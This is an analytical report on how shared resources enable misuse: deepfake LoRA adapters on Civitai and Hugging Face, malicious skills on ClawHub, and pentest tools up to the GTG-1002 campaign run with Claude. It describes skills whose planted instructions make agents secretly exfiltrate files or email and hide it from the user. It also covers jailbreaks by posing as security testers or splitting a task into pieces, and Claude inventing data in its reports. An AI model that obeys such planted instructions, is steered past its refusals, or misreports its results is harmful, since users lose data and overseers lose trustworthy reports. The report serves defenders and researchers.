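An image model can draw a castle because its training data contained many pictures of castles. It may do poorly with a particular illustrator's style or a minor cartoon character because it was trained on few examples of them. A hobbyist could fix this by retraining all the model's weights on new pictures, but that takes a lot of memory and computing power.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common alternative, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The weights in one layer form a matrix, or table of numbers, *W*. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose product is the same size as *W*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If *B* has 10 columns and *A* has 10 rows, together they hold 20,000, so training adjusts just 2% as many numbers. The finished adapter contains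 only the correction, and anyone with the same base model can load it.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found, from tutorials and model descriptions, that people could train an adapter with as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Such cards are expensive, but gamers buy them. Someone who downloads a finished adapter can skip the training.

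### One marketplace for styles, characters and people

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. Users could post "bounties", offering a small payment for a particular picture or model. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA, which the buyer could reuse and share.

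Fictional characters were the main subject of 30% of the requests. Others asked for clothing, scenery, logos or T-shirt designs. Almost half of all requests involved adult content, most of which did not appear to target a real person. The researchers found 323 requests for real people, about 7% of the total, including 289 for women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but the true number may be higher. The researchers' AI classifier read only the text of requests that Civitai had rated as adult, so it would have missed a person who appeared only in the pictures.

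When Civitai launched its bounty system, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that people used it to request both art styles and named women. At least one early bounty sought images of a private person with no significant public presence online. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) report in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that Civitai also ranked the makers of celebrity models on a leaderboard. Of the 221,304 models and other files they surveyed on the site, 33,804, or about 15%, carried a flag for depicting a real person.

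The payments were small. Bounties paid about $5 or $6 on average, though some buyers may have paid more outside the site. Hawkins and colleagues found that celebrity models had received about $1,500 in tips altogether. Status and personal interest were probably stronger motives than income for most makers, and Civitai's rankings gave them status.

### Counting the deepfake models

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of all 34,439 Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the site launched in November 2022. They make up nearly all of the study's widely quoted total of almost 35,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Four in five were LoRAs. One user had uploaded 975 models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

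The researchers then looked more closely at variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They excluded rarely used variants, read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349, and labelled about 2,080 as deepfake models. Of these, 96% depicted women, and fewer than 200 were on Hugging Face.

Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. In the labelled sample, 29% of Flux variants depicted real people, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion variants. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the growth to Flux's better pictures and cheaper customisation. The timing fits this explanation, and the rise in total uploads suggests that makers were not simply switching models. However, the study did not compare celebrity models with other uploads, so part of the rise may reflect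 Civitai's general growth.

### What the records reveal about use

A model's name usually makes clear whom it depicts, but its tags are a much weaker guide to what people do with it. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy", and fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but "sexy" does not necessarily mean nude.

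Download counts have a similar problem, since someone who downloads a model may make thousands of images with it or none. Some uses are also defensible, such as satire of a politician. Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that the people depicted had consented, which is a reason to object even to clothed images. But they could not measure how many of the images were sexual.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, measured use more directly by setting up its own image tools on Hugging Face and monitoring the requests. Its report, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), found that 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, which is about 61% of all requests. Women were the targets in 95% of cases and minors in 6.7%. These percentages show heavy demand for such images where nothing blocks the requests, but they can't be applied to Civitai's downloads,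 because an unmoderated tool may attract people whom ChatGPT or Gemini has already refused.

### Payment companies and the Civitai ban

In August 2024 Civitai prohibited bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that users kept posting them. Pressure from payment companies had more effect the following year. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that this pressure led Civitai to stop users from earning money on content that depicted real people and to make that content harder to find. Even so, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May 2025 customers could no longer use a card to buy the site's currency or start a membership.

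The same month, Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. It cited new laws in the United States and Europe and the payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In July a similar site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted celebrity models for the same reason. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic models, so the pressure also affected people who made lawful adult images of invented characters.

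Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but its users had already begun copying them. 404 Media checked Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and found that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Hundreds of people joined a Discord channel to organise the copying, and some shared a program that transferred models in batches. Users gave the copies names such as "Test model" and built a separate website to index them.

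About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on one site. The number still in circulation must be higher, because nobody can recall the copies on people's own computers, which is also true of uncensored language models. The ban still made the models harder to find. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not turn up the disguised copies, so a newcomer had to learn about the index first. Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models that journalists reported to it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

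### How beginners get the ability

Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025 in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image Communities*. On 4chan, experienced users taught newcomers to run image models at home, and shared adapters, training pictures and guides through temporary file-hosting services and private messaging apps. On Reddit, promoters earned commissions by referring people to commercial "nudification" apps, which alter a photo to make its subject look naked.

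The adapters were still circulating after Civitai's ban and the new US law, and many forum users knew about the law but were unconcerned. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that new laws had little apparent effect. However, their data begin after both changes, so they cannot show whether activity fell. Anyone the ban or the law had deterred would also be missing from the discussions.

The skilled hackers and AI laboratories in the earlier cases could often have managed without ordinary users' contributions, though with more effort. Many people who want a sexual image of a classmate or colleague could not train a model and may not know how to run one. They can make the image only because they have a finished adapter, a free interface and help from strangers on a forum. The term "capable misusers" better fits the people who teach them or build the tools. There can also be far more of these unskilled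 users, each with a different victim, so banning the most active adapter makers would reduce the supply of new adapters but leave many people able to use the existing ones.

People who make sexual deepfakes have alternatives to adapters. Commercial nudification sites need only a single photo and no technical skill. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that one such site's main domain had 1.98 million visits in October 2025. General image editors can now do the same thing. AI Forensics found that seven of the nine most popular editing tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. AI Forensics also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, which are tools that people can run on Hugging Face's website, and found that only 3% showed signs of checking their output.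 None checked the request or the uploaded photo, as the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) noted in a letter to Hugging Face's chief executive.

Someone who wants to alter one photo therefore no longer needs an adapter, though adapters remain useful for making many new images of the same person. Early users got much of their ability from adapters made by hobbyists, but newer users can get it from a general image editor run on a free website.

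### What the US and EU laws prohibit

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms that host such an image to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted or someone acting for them. Medeiros and colleagues point out that most others in the supply chain face no liability under existing US law. The Act does not prohibit publishing an adapter, teaching someone to use it or making an image that nobody shares.

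The European Union regulates the AI systems themselves. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers may not offer a system intended for these purposes. They may offer a system that can foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification only if it has reasonable safeguards.

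Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The AI Act calls users "deployers" and excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition, so the ban may not cover someone making images at home, although national criminal law might. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

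The regulation covers any AI system, which undercuts Stan's argument in July that the ban would miss the tools on Hugging Face because they are not apps. An editor that undresses people on request also appears to lack reasonable safeguards. An adapter is a harder case because it does nothing until someone loads it into a model. Under the regulation, open-source release also affects which corrective measures count as reasonable, presumably because a developer cannot change copies that others have already downloaded.

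In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the ban to explicitly cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites that direct visitors to nudification tools. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women, about one in six of the women members, to sexual deepfakes. A page counted even if it only placed a link to an AI tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, still online.

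*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has begun questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach people through their platforms. This could cut off the easiest route for people with no technical skill, but it would not affect adapters that people share privately and run at home.

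## Marketplaces for agent skills

People who use AI agents also share add-ons for them, called skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with a few scripts, for doing a particular job, such as summarising videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and other agent developers soon adopted it. Thousands of people now publish skills on public marketplaces, mostly for ordinary purposes. Attackers also publish skills there, which can steal the passwords of people who install them.

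### What a skill contains and what it can reach

Every skill has a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions in plain language. The agent reads the names and descriptions when it starts. If a user's request matches a skill, the agent loads the full instructions, follows them and runs any scripts they call for. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising data files whose last step is to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. This attack needs no malicious code, because the agent uploads the file itself.

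A skill works with whatever access the agent already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found signs that half could run commands on the user's computer and that 13% could reach credentials, such as passwords and API keys. A skill's author can list tools in the SKILL.md file that the agent may use without asking the user first, but the list does not restrict the skill to those tools. Only 770 skills had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do.

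Broad access is not evidence of an attack, since a skill that sends email has to log in to an email account. Seven in ten of the skills had at least one powerful capability, but an automated review flagged only about one in twenty as suspicious or malicious. Users have trouble telling dangerous skills from useful ones because both may need the same access.

### What attracts attackers

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular as a personal assistant in early 2026. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 65,175 skills there on 22 June, with 62.3 million total downloads and a median of 515 per skill. Even allowing for repeat downloads, that is a large audience for an author with no website or reputation.

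Honest publishers also make attackers more credible, because a fake wallet tracker looks plausible among working tools. Users could warn one another, but 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. The computers that run agents are also valuable targets, because people connect their agents to email, calendars, cloud services and cryptocurrency wallets, and often keep the keys to these accounts on the same machine.

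### The ClawHub campaigns

Attackers began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub on 27 January 2026, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills*. A few days later the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the site and judged 341 malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of them to one campaign.

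The campaign's skills posed as wallet trackers, YouTube tools and connections to Google Workspace, and some had names that were misspellings of "ClawHub". Their instructions required the user to install another program first. On Windows, this was a program that recorded keystrokes, inside a password-protected archive that antivirus software could not open. On a Mac, a command downloaded what Koi identified as Atomic Stealer, which steals saved passwords, browser data and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, so the attackers did not need to write it themselves.

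The other six skills used different methods. A weather skill sent the agent's configuration file, which can contain keys, to an outside address. Another skill, a working search tool for a prediction market, contained a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the computer. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, and ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

ClawHub responded by letting users report skills. It then added VirusTotal, which checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, and its own automated review, ClawScan. Even so, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two posed as trading assistants and used the same fake prerequisite as the original campaign. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third skill hid its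 download command in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to read. Another company, JFrog, had publicly reported that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The remaining two contained no conventional malware, so an antivirus engine is unlikely to catch schemes like these. One claimed to compare banks and brokers, but had the agent recommend them through links that earned its author a commission. The other had users' agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could buy a new token cheaply before giving any to the agents, then sell at a profit to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

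OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that the chip company NVIDIA would help screen skills. Unit 42's five skills are examples, so they don't show how many got through. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, including Koi's product, so Koi and Unit 42 are not fully independent sources.

### Why the counts disagree

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest studies of malicious skills. In January 2026 the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two sites that index skills on GitHub, neither of them ClawHub. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran each one in an isolated environment with fake credentials as bait. They reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills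 collected.

One actor had made 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), each imitating a different brand with largely identical text. Most of the harmful content was in written instructions, not code. One email skill, for example, contained instructions for the agent to secretly copy messages to an attacker's address and not mention it. The two sites removed or delisted all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them, but delisting does not delete the original files from GitHub. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, could still retrieve 57 of the skills, although some removals may have come later.

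Other teams reported very different numbers of malicious skills. Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces and confirmed 400 as malicious. The security company Snyk confirmed 76 on ClawHub in its *Technical Report* (2026). *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published ClawHub's own automated verdicts, which labelled 206 skills malicious.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
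|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | 98,380 on two GitHub indexes | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi | early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk's *Technical Report* | probably February | 3,984 on ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, updated | 16 February | over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | around March | 150,108 on seven marketplaces | 400 | 0.27% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 | 0.31% |

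Much of the difference comes from where and when each team looked. Koi audited a small marketplace days after a mass upload, while Liu and colleagues studied much larger indexes of GitHub projects that the ClawHub campaign had not targeted. The 12% and 0.16% figures are each correct for the skills they cover, but neither applies to skills in general. ClawHub also grew so much that the 824 malicious skills would have made up only 1.3% of the marketplace by late June, even if they had all stayed online.

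Attackers also upload the same skill under many names. The Chinese security company Antiy reported 1,184 malicious skills from one coordinated campaign on ClawHub, a figure that counts uploads rather than distinct attacks. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *MalSkillBench*. They collected 703 malicious skills themselves and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703, only 193 remained. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 reported samples from ClawHub's archive, of which only 100 were unique. The number of unique skills is a better guide to how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise, although the number of uploads does show how much of the catalogue the attackers filled.

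Snyk also counted copies separately, but its figure is low because it included only skills its researchers had confirmed by hand. They did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a skill malicious. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills from Liu and colleagues' study and classified only 95 as malicious, because they required evidence that the author intended to compromise the user. They judged 34 of the others benign and the rest risky or suspicious. Liu and colleagues consider 157 a minimum. They checked a sample of 413 suspicious but unconfirmed skills and found that 93% contained triggers that had not activated during the 60-second test. A dormant trigger is not necessarily harmful, but if most dormant triggers were, the true total would be in the thousands.

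The highest figures combine malicious skills with insecure or suspicious ones. ClawHub labelled another 25,504 skills suspicious, and including them would raise the share from 0.31% to 38%. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) cites reports that up to 47% of ClawHub skills show malicious behaviour or security issues.

### Ordinary users as victims

Ordinary users made ClawHub worth attacking, and attackers clearly used it to attempt theft. It is much less clear how many people they harmed. Koi and the academic studies counted the malicious skills on offer, not infected computers. Downloads are not a reliable measure of harm either, because some may have come from people who never used the skill or did not install the fake prerequisite.

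Criminals were already spreading malware through browser extensions and code libraries. Guo and colleagues found a calculator skill with almost the same remote-control code as a malicious Python package. ClawHub gave attackers a new channel, which had little screening at first, and access to agents that may carry out an instruction a person would question.

Theft from one user can also help other misusers. Some of the skills in Liu and colleagues' study searched for keys to Anthropic accounts, and thieves could sell those keys to the resellers described earlier.

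The token scheme depended more on ordinary users than the thefts did. A password thief can profit from one victim, but the token's operator needed many agents to provide the money and the appearance of demand.

### Skills as tools for attacking others

A marketplace could also help misusers by supplying them with tools, such as a security tester's skill for finding weaknesses in websites. Much less evidence of this exists, partly because researchers have mostly looked for skills that harm the person who installs them. Yang and colleagues' definition of a malicious skill would exclude one that openly helped its user write phishing emails, because that skill would not be designed to compromise its user. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests how agents handle risky skills, includes attack categories such as secretly changing an agent's decisions and leaving hidden programs behind.

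Liu and colleagues found some dual-use skills. Legitimate security tools, including ones for penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses), made up 4.9% of their sample of 413 unconfirmed skills. At that rate, all 4,130 unconfirmed skills would include about 200 such tools. Skills that matched none of the suspicious patterns could include more. But they did not connect any of these tools to an attack on another person.

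A skilled attacker would probably save little effort by using skills from these marketplaces. A skill is mostly written instructions, which an expert could write or have a model write, and public attack frameworks such as PentAGI already automate more of an attack. An attacker who installs a stranger's skill also risks being attacked through it. As with uncensored models, people with less experience might gain more.

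Researchers have published malicious skills too. *MalSkillBench* includes 3,214 that Guo and colleagues generated with AI, each of which worked in a test environment. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) argues that releasing real malicious skills is justified because anyone could already get them from marketplaces. That argument does not cover newly generated skills, although Guo and colleagues based theirs on known attacks. Liu and colleagues require people to state their affiliation and purpose before getting the full samples.

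### What scanners catch and whom they block

ClawHub's review uses three scanners. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a rule-based scanner searches for suspicious patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what a skill's instructions would have an agent do. ClawScan then uses a language model to weigh their results and give a verdict.

The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, found that all three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. Of the skills with any flag, 82% were flagged by only one scanner. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawScan called malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. But SkillSpector flagged 75% of those that ClawScan called suspicious. ClawScan's verdicts are also automated, so these figures measure agreement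 between the tools rather than their accuracy.

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers labelled 180 skills and decided that 69 needed a closer look. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that needed one, VirusTotal 25% and the rule-based scanner 22%. These percentages are not malware detection rates, because the reviewers flagged privacy and financial concerns as well as attacks. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, and these may not be typical of ClawHub.

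Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious skills and 591 benign ones. Skill-vetter, a set of instructions that a coding agent follows to review a skill, performed best overall. With the model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of the benign ones. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner blocked no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

When malicious skills are rare, even a low error rate can affect many honest publishers. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 0.3% are malicious, about the share in ClawHub's verdicts. Skill-vetter would catch 279 of the 300 malicious skills but also block about 6,280 benign ones, more than 22 for every malicious skill it caught. If 12% were malicious, as Koi found in February, about two in three blocks would be correct. The scanner is therefore much more useful during a mass attack, when a larger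 share of skills is malicious.

The false-alarm rate may be lower in practice, because some of the benign skills in the test had already been mistaken for attacks by other researchers. Wang and colleagues' scanner wrongly flagged only 220 of the 150,108 skills they collected. But they could not measure how many malicious skills it missed, and a scanner that flags fewer skills can raise fewer false alarms while missing more attacks.

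Scanners often flag skills for actions they need to perform to work. Access to credentials or local settings caused 36% of the false alarms that Yang and colleagues examined. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent an API key to the company that had issued the key, which is normal. Another flagged the official installation command for a programming tool. Makers of security tools face a similar problem because their work legitimately involves passwords and known attacks.

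SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues checked. Koc and colleagues say its findings are advice and do not block a skill by themselves, but a warning could still drive users away from a small publisher. If nearly half the catalogue carries warnings, users may also start to ignore them, including the few that matter.

Better instructions can make scanners more accurate. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompts to address the mistakes they had found, and the scanner improved in eight of nine tests. A marketplace could also block skills only when there is strong evidence of an attack and send doubtful ones to human reviewers, though someone would have to pay the reviewers.

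Agents could also limit the damage from malicious skills that scanners miss. If an agent treated a skill's list of tools as a limit, rather than as permission to use those tools without asking, a weather skill could not read passwords unless the user allowed it. Honest publishers could then show that their skills need little access. But users would have to approve more requests, and an email skill would still need access to the messages an attacker wants to copy.

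## Security-testing tools, from Cobalt Strike to AI agents

Some skills on agent marketplaces are tools for penetration testing, the attacks that companies commission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Testers shared such tools long before AI agents existed. One reason, according to *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), is that skilled testers are scarce, and better software lets the same people check more systems. Defenders also need realistic simulated attacks to test whether their alarms work.

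Metasploit is a free program that contains ready-made attacks on known flaws. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes that these include EternalBlue, a set of Windows attacks that reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency and that criminals used to spread the WannaCry ransomware. A tester can use the same attacks to check whether a client has fixed the flaws. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated testing, argues that tools like Metasploit have stayed open source despite their misuse because many small and medium-sized organisations cannot afford enough testing.

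Governments have tried to control the trade in intrusion software. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, classed it with other goods that have both civilian and military uses. A 2021 EU regulation does the same.

### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

Security testers use Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool dating from 2012, to test what happens after an intruder gets into a network. The tester installs a small program called a beacon on a computer inside the client's network. The beacon contacts a server the tester controls and carries out instructions from it, while the client's security staff try to detect the intrusion.

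Fortra, the company that has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, vets its customers and once refused to sell Microsoft a copy. Criminals avoided the vetting by stealing older versions and disabling the licence checks. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links these "cracked" copies to ransomware families behind more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In 2021, attackers with a cracked copy took over more than 80% of the computer system of Ireland's public health service. Microsoft also saw groups acting for foreign governments, including those of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran, use cracked copies.

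Bob Erdman, who leads research and development for Fortra, says in TechTarget's *Pursuing strategic partnerships to tackle Cobalt Strike abuse* that attackers like tools such as Cobalt Strike because somebody else has done "the heavy lifting". Paying customers fund that work. Their use of the tool also gives attackers some cover because, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, security staff may find it hard to tell a criminal's use of Cobalt Strike from an authorised test. This cover works best against organisations that commission such tests.

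### The crackdown and the 80% figure

On 31 March 2023, a US federal court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC (a group that healthcare organisations use to share information about threats) to disrupt the servers that controlled cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The three argued that the criminals had infringed the copyright in Fortra's and Microsoft's software. Erdman says this civil route was much faster than a criminal case.

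Microsoft had built a program that searched the internet for Cobalt Strike servers. Each copy of the software carries a watermark that identifies its licence, and Fortra supplied more than 200 watermarks that it had linked to 3,500 unauthorised servers. When the partners found a match, an automated system sent the hosting company a request to take the server offline. The search found nearly 1,000 cracked servers a day when the operation began. Later in 2023 the daily number had fallen by 25% worldwide and by 50% in the United States, where hosting companies respond quickly to copyright notices.

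Police also pursued the cracked copies. In July 2024, at the end of a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency, they flagged 690 addresses to hosting companies, which took down 593. In March 2025 Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years.

Erdman explained that the 80% refers to the number of systems the partners can see online on a given day. The announcement gives no daily counts. The figure covers only running servers, so it excludes copies on criminals' own computers, which no takedown can delete. The count would also fall if criminals hid their servers better. Most of the remaining servers are in a few countries or with hosting companies that respond slowly or, Erdman suspects, have some protection from the state.

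Other companies' data show a smaller change, though over a different period. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the control servers it linked to security-testing tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. The report describes the fall in Cobalt Strike detections as slight and says the share fell partly because Recorded Future tracked more tools. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted more than 6,000 Cobalt Strike addresses during 2025, more than for any other tool.

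These counts don't contradict Fortra's, because much of the 80% fall came before 2025 and the other companies did not separate cracked copies from licensed ones. An annual total is also much larger than a daily one. If each of Bridewell's addresses stayed active for two weeks, about 230 would have been online at any time. Daily counts can also be too high, because one machine can answer at many addresses. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes hundreds of apparent servers that came online in December 2025 and were probably three or four physical machines.

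The crackdown is one of the few cases where somebody took a shared tool away from misusers and watched what they did next. Some moved to other tools. Erdman reports growing use of similar software, including open-source programs. Bridewell found that Sliver, one alternative, had strengthened its position in second place. Recorded Future saw the share of RedGuard, another alternative, rise from about 2% to 5%, though its wider tracking may have affected this figure too.

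A copyright claim is little help against this shift. Metasploit's licence, for example, lets anyone use the program, so its owner cannot call a criminal's copy unauthorised. The server counts also do not show whether ransomware attacks fell. The closest measure of harm is the number of infected victims' addresses, which fell by roughly two-thirds in 2023, but it covers only victims connected to web domains the partners had seized.

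### Connecting tools to a model

Cobalt Strike still needs a person to decide what to do next. An AI agent can make many of those decisions itself if it can operate the tools. Developers can now connect agents to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which some visitors to the decoy servers described earlier were looking for. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares it to a USB-C port, because one kind of connection works with many devices.

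A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that describes what a tool can do and what information it needs. An AI application passes that description to its model. When the model calls the tool, the server runs it and returns the result. Connecting ten applications to twenty tools takes 30 pieces of software with MCP, one for each application and one for each tool, but could take 200 without a standard.

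Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation a year later. By then, its software kits had more than 97 million downloads a month, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2025). Many of those downloads were probably automatic, but they reflect a lot of ordinary work, such as connecting a model to a calendar or a company database.

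### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and reports that it targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

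The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Its own development work went mainly into connecting these tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through MCP servers. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including the choice of data to steal.

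The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests. They split the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. The story was believable because real testers make similar requests, so the group took its cover story, as well as its tools, from the security profession. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

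Claude exaggerated its findings, sometimes invented data, and reported stolen passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Models have improved since then, so the campaign is a poor guide to what a similar group could achieve now. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, and its report describes the tools by type without naming them.

Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* reports a second case, in which APT31, a hacking group linked to China, tried out HexStrike while posing as a security expert to Google's Gemini model. HexStrike is a public set of security tools connected through MCP. In February 2026, Google described APT31's use of the tools as a trial and said it had not yet seen state groups gain any breakthrough capability from AI.

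### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own system for running the tools together. Public frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of that system. In PentAGI, one agent receives the goal and divides the work among others that research the target, plan the attack and run commands, according to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*. The activist who attacked European political parties with stolen keys and the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies both used public frameworks of this kind. Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that several of the operations it investigated ran on such frameworks or modified versions of them.

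A framework can also make a model more compliant. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a study of a testing agent called ARTEMIS, whose underlying models often refused offensive tasks when asked directly but completed them inside the agent. The survey classed 60 of the 113 security systems it reviewed as offensive or usable for both attack and defence, so a rule against publishing anything an attacker could use would cover about half of them.

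Developers of these frameworks argue that they add little risk because the tools are already public. *PentestChain* (2026), which presents one such framework, describes the added risk as one of "accessibility and scale, not of capability". That is probably right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because GTG-1002's tools were public too and the group built its own way to use them at scale. By default, PentestChain attacks only targets that its user has listed in advance. This helps an honest tester avoid attacking the wrong system, but a misuser can list the victim's system.

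### What 832 banned accounts show

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

The score combines the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent gets a lot of help building malware, but investigators know of no victim. If the three parts were scored 8, 8 and 0 out of 10, multiplying them would give 0 and adding them would give 16. Addition keeps the case on the investigators'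 list, but the total doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, so the rise from 33% to 56% does not mean that successful attacks increased by the same proportion.

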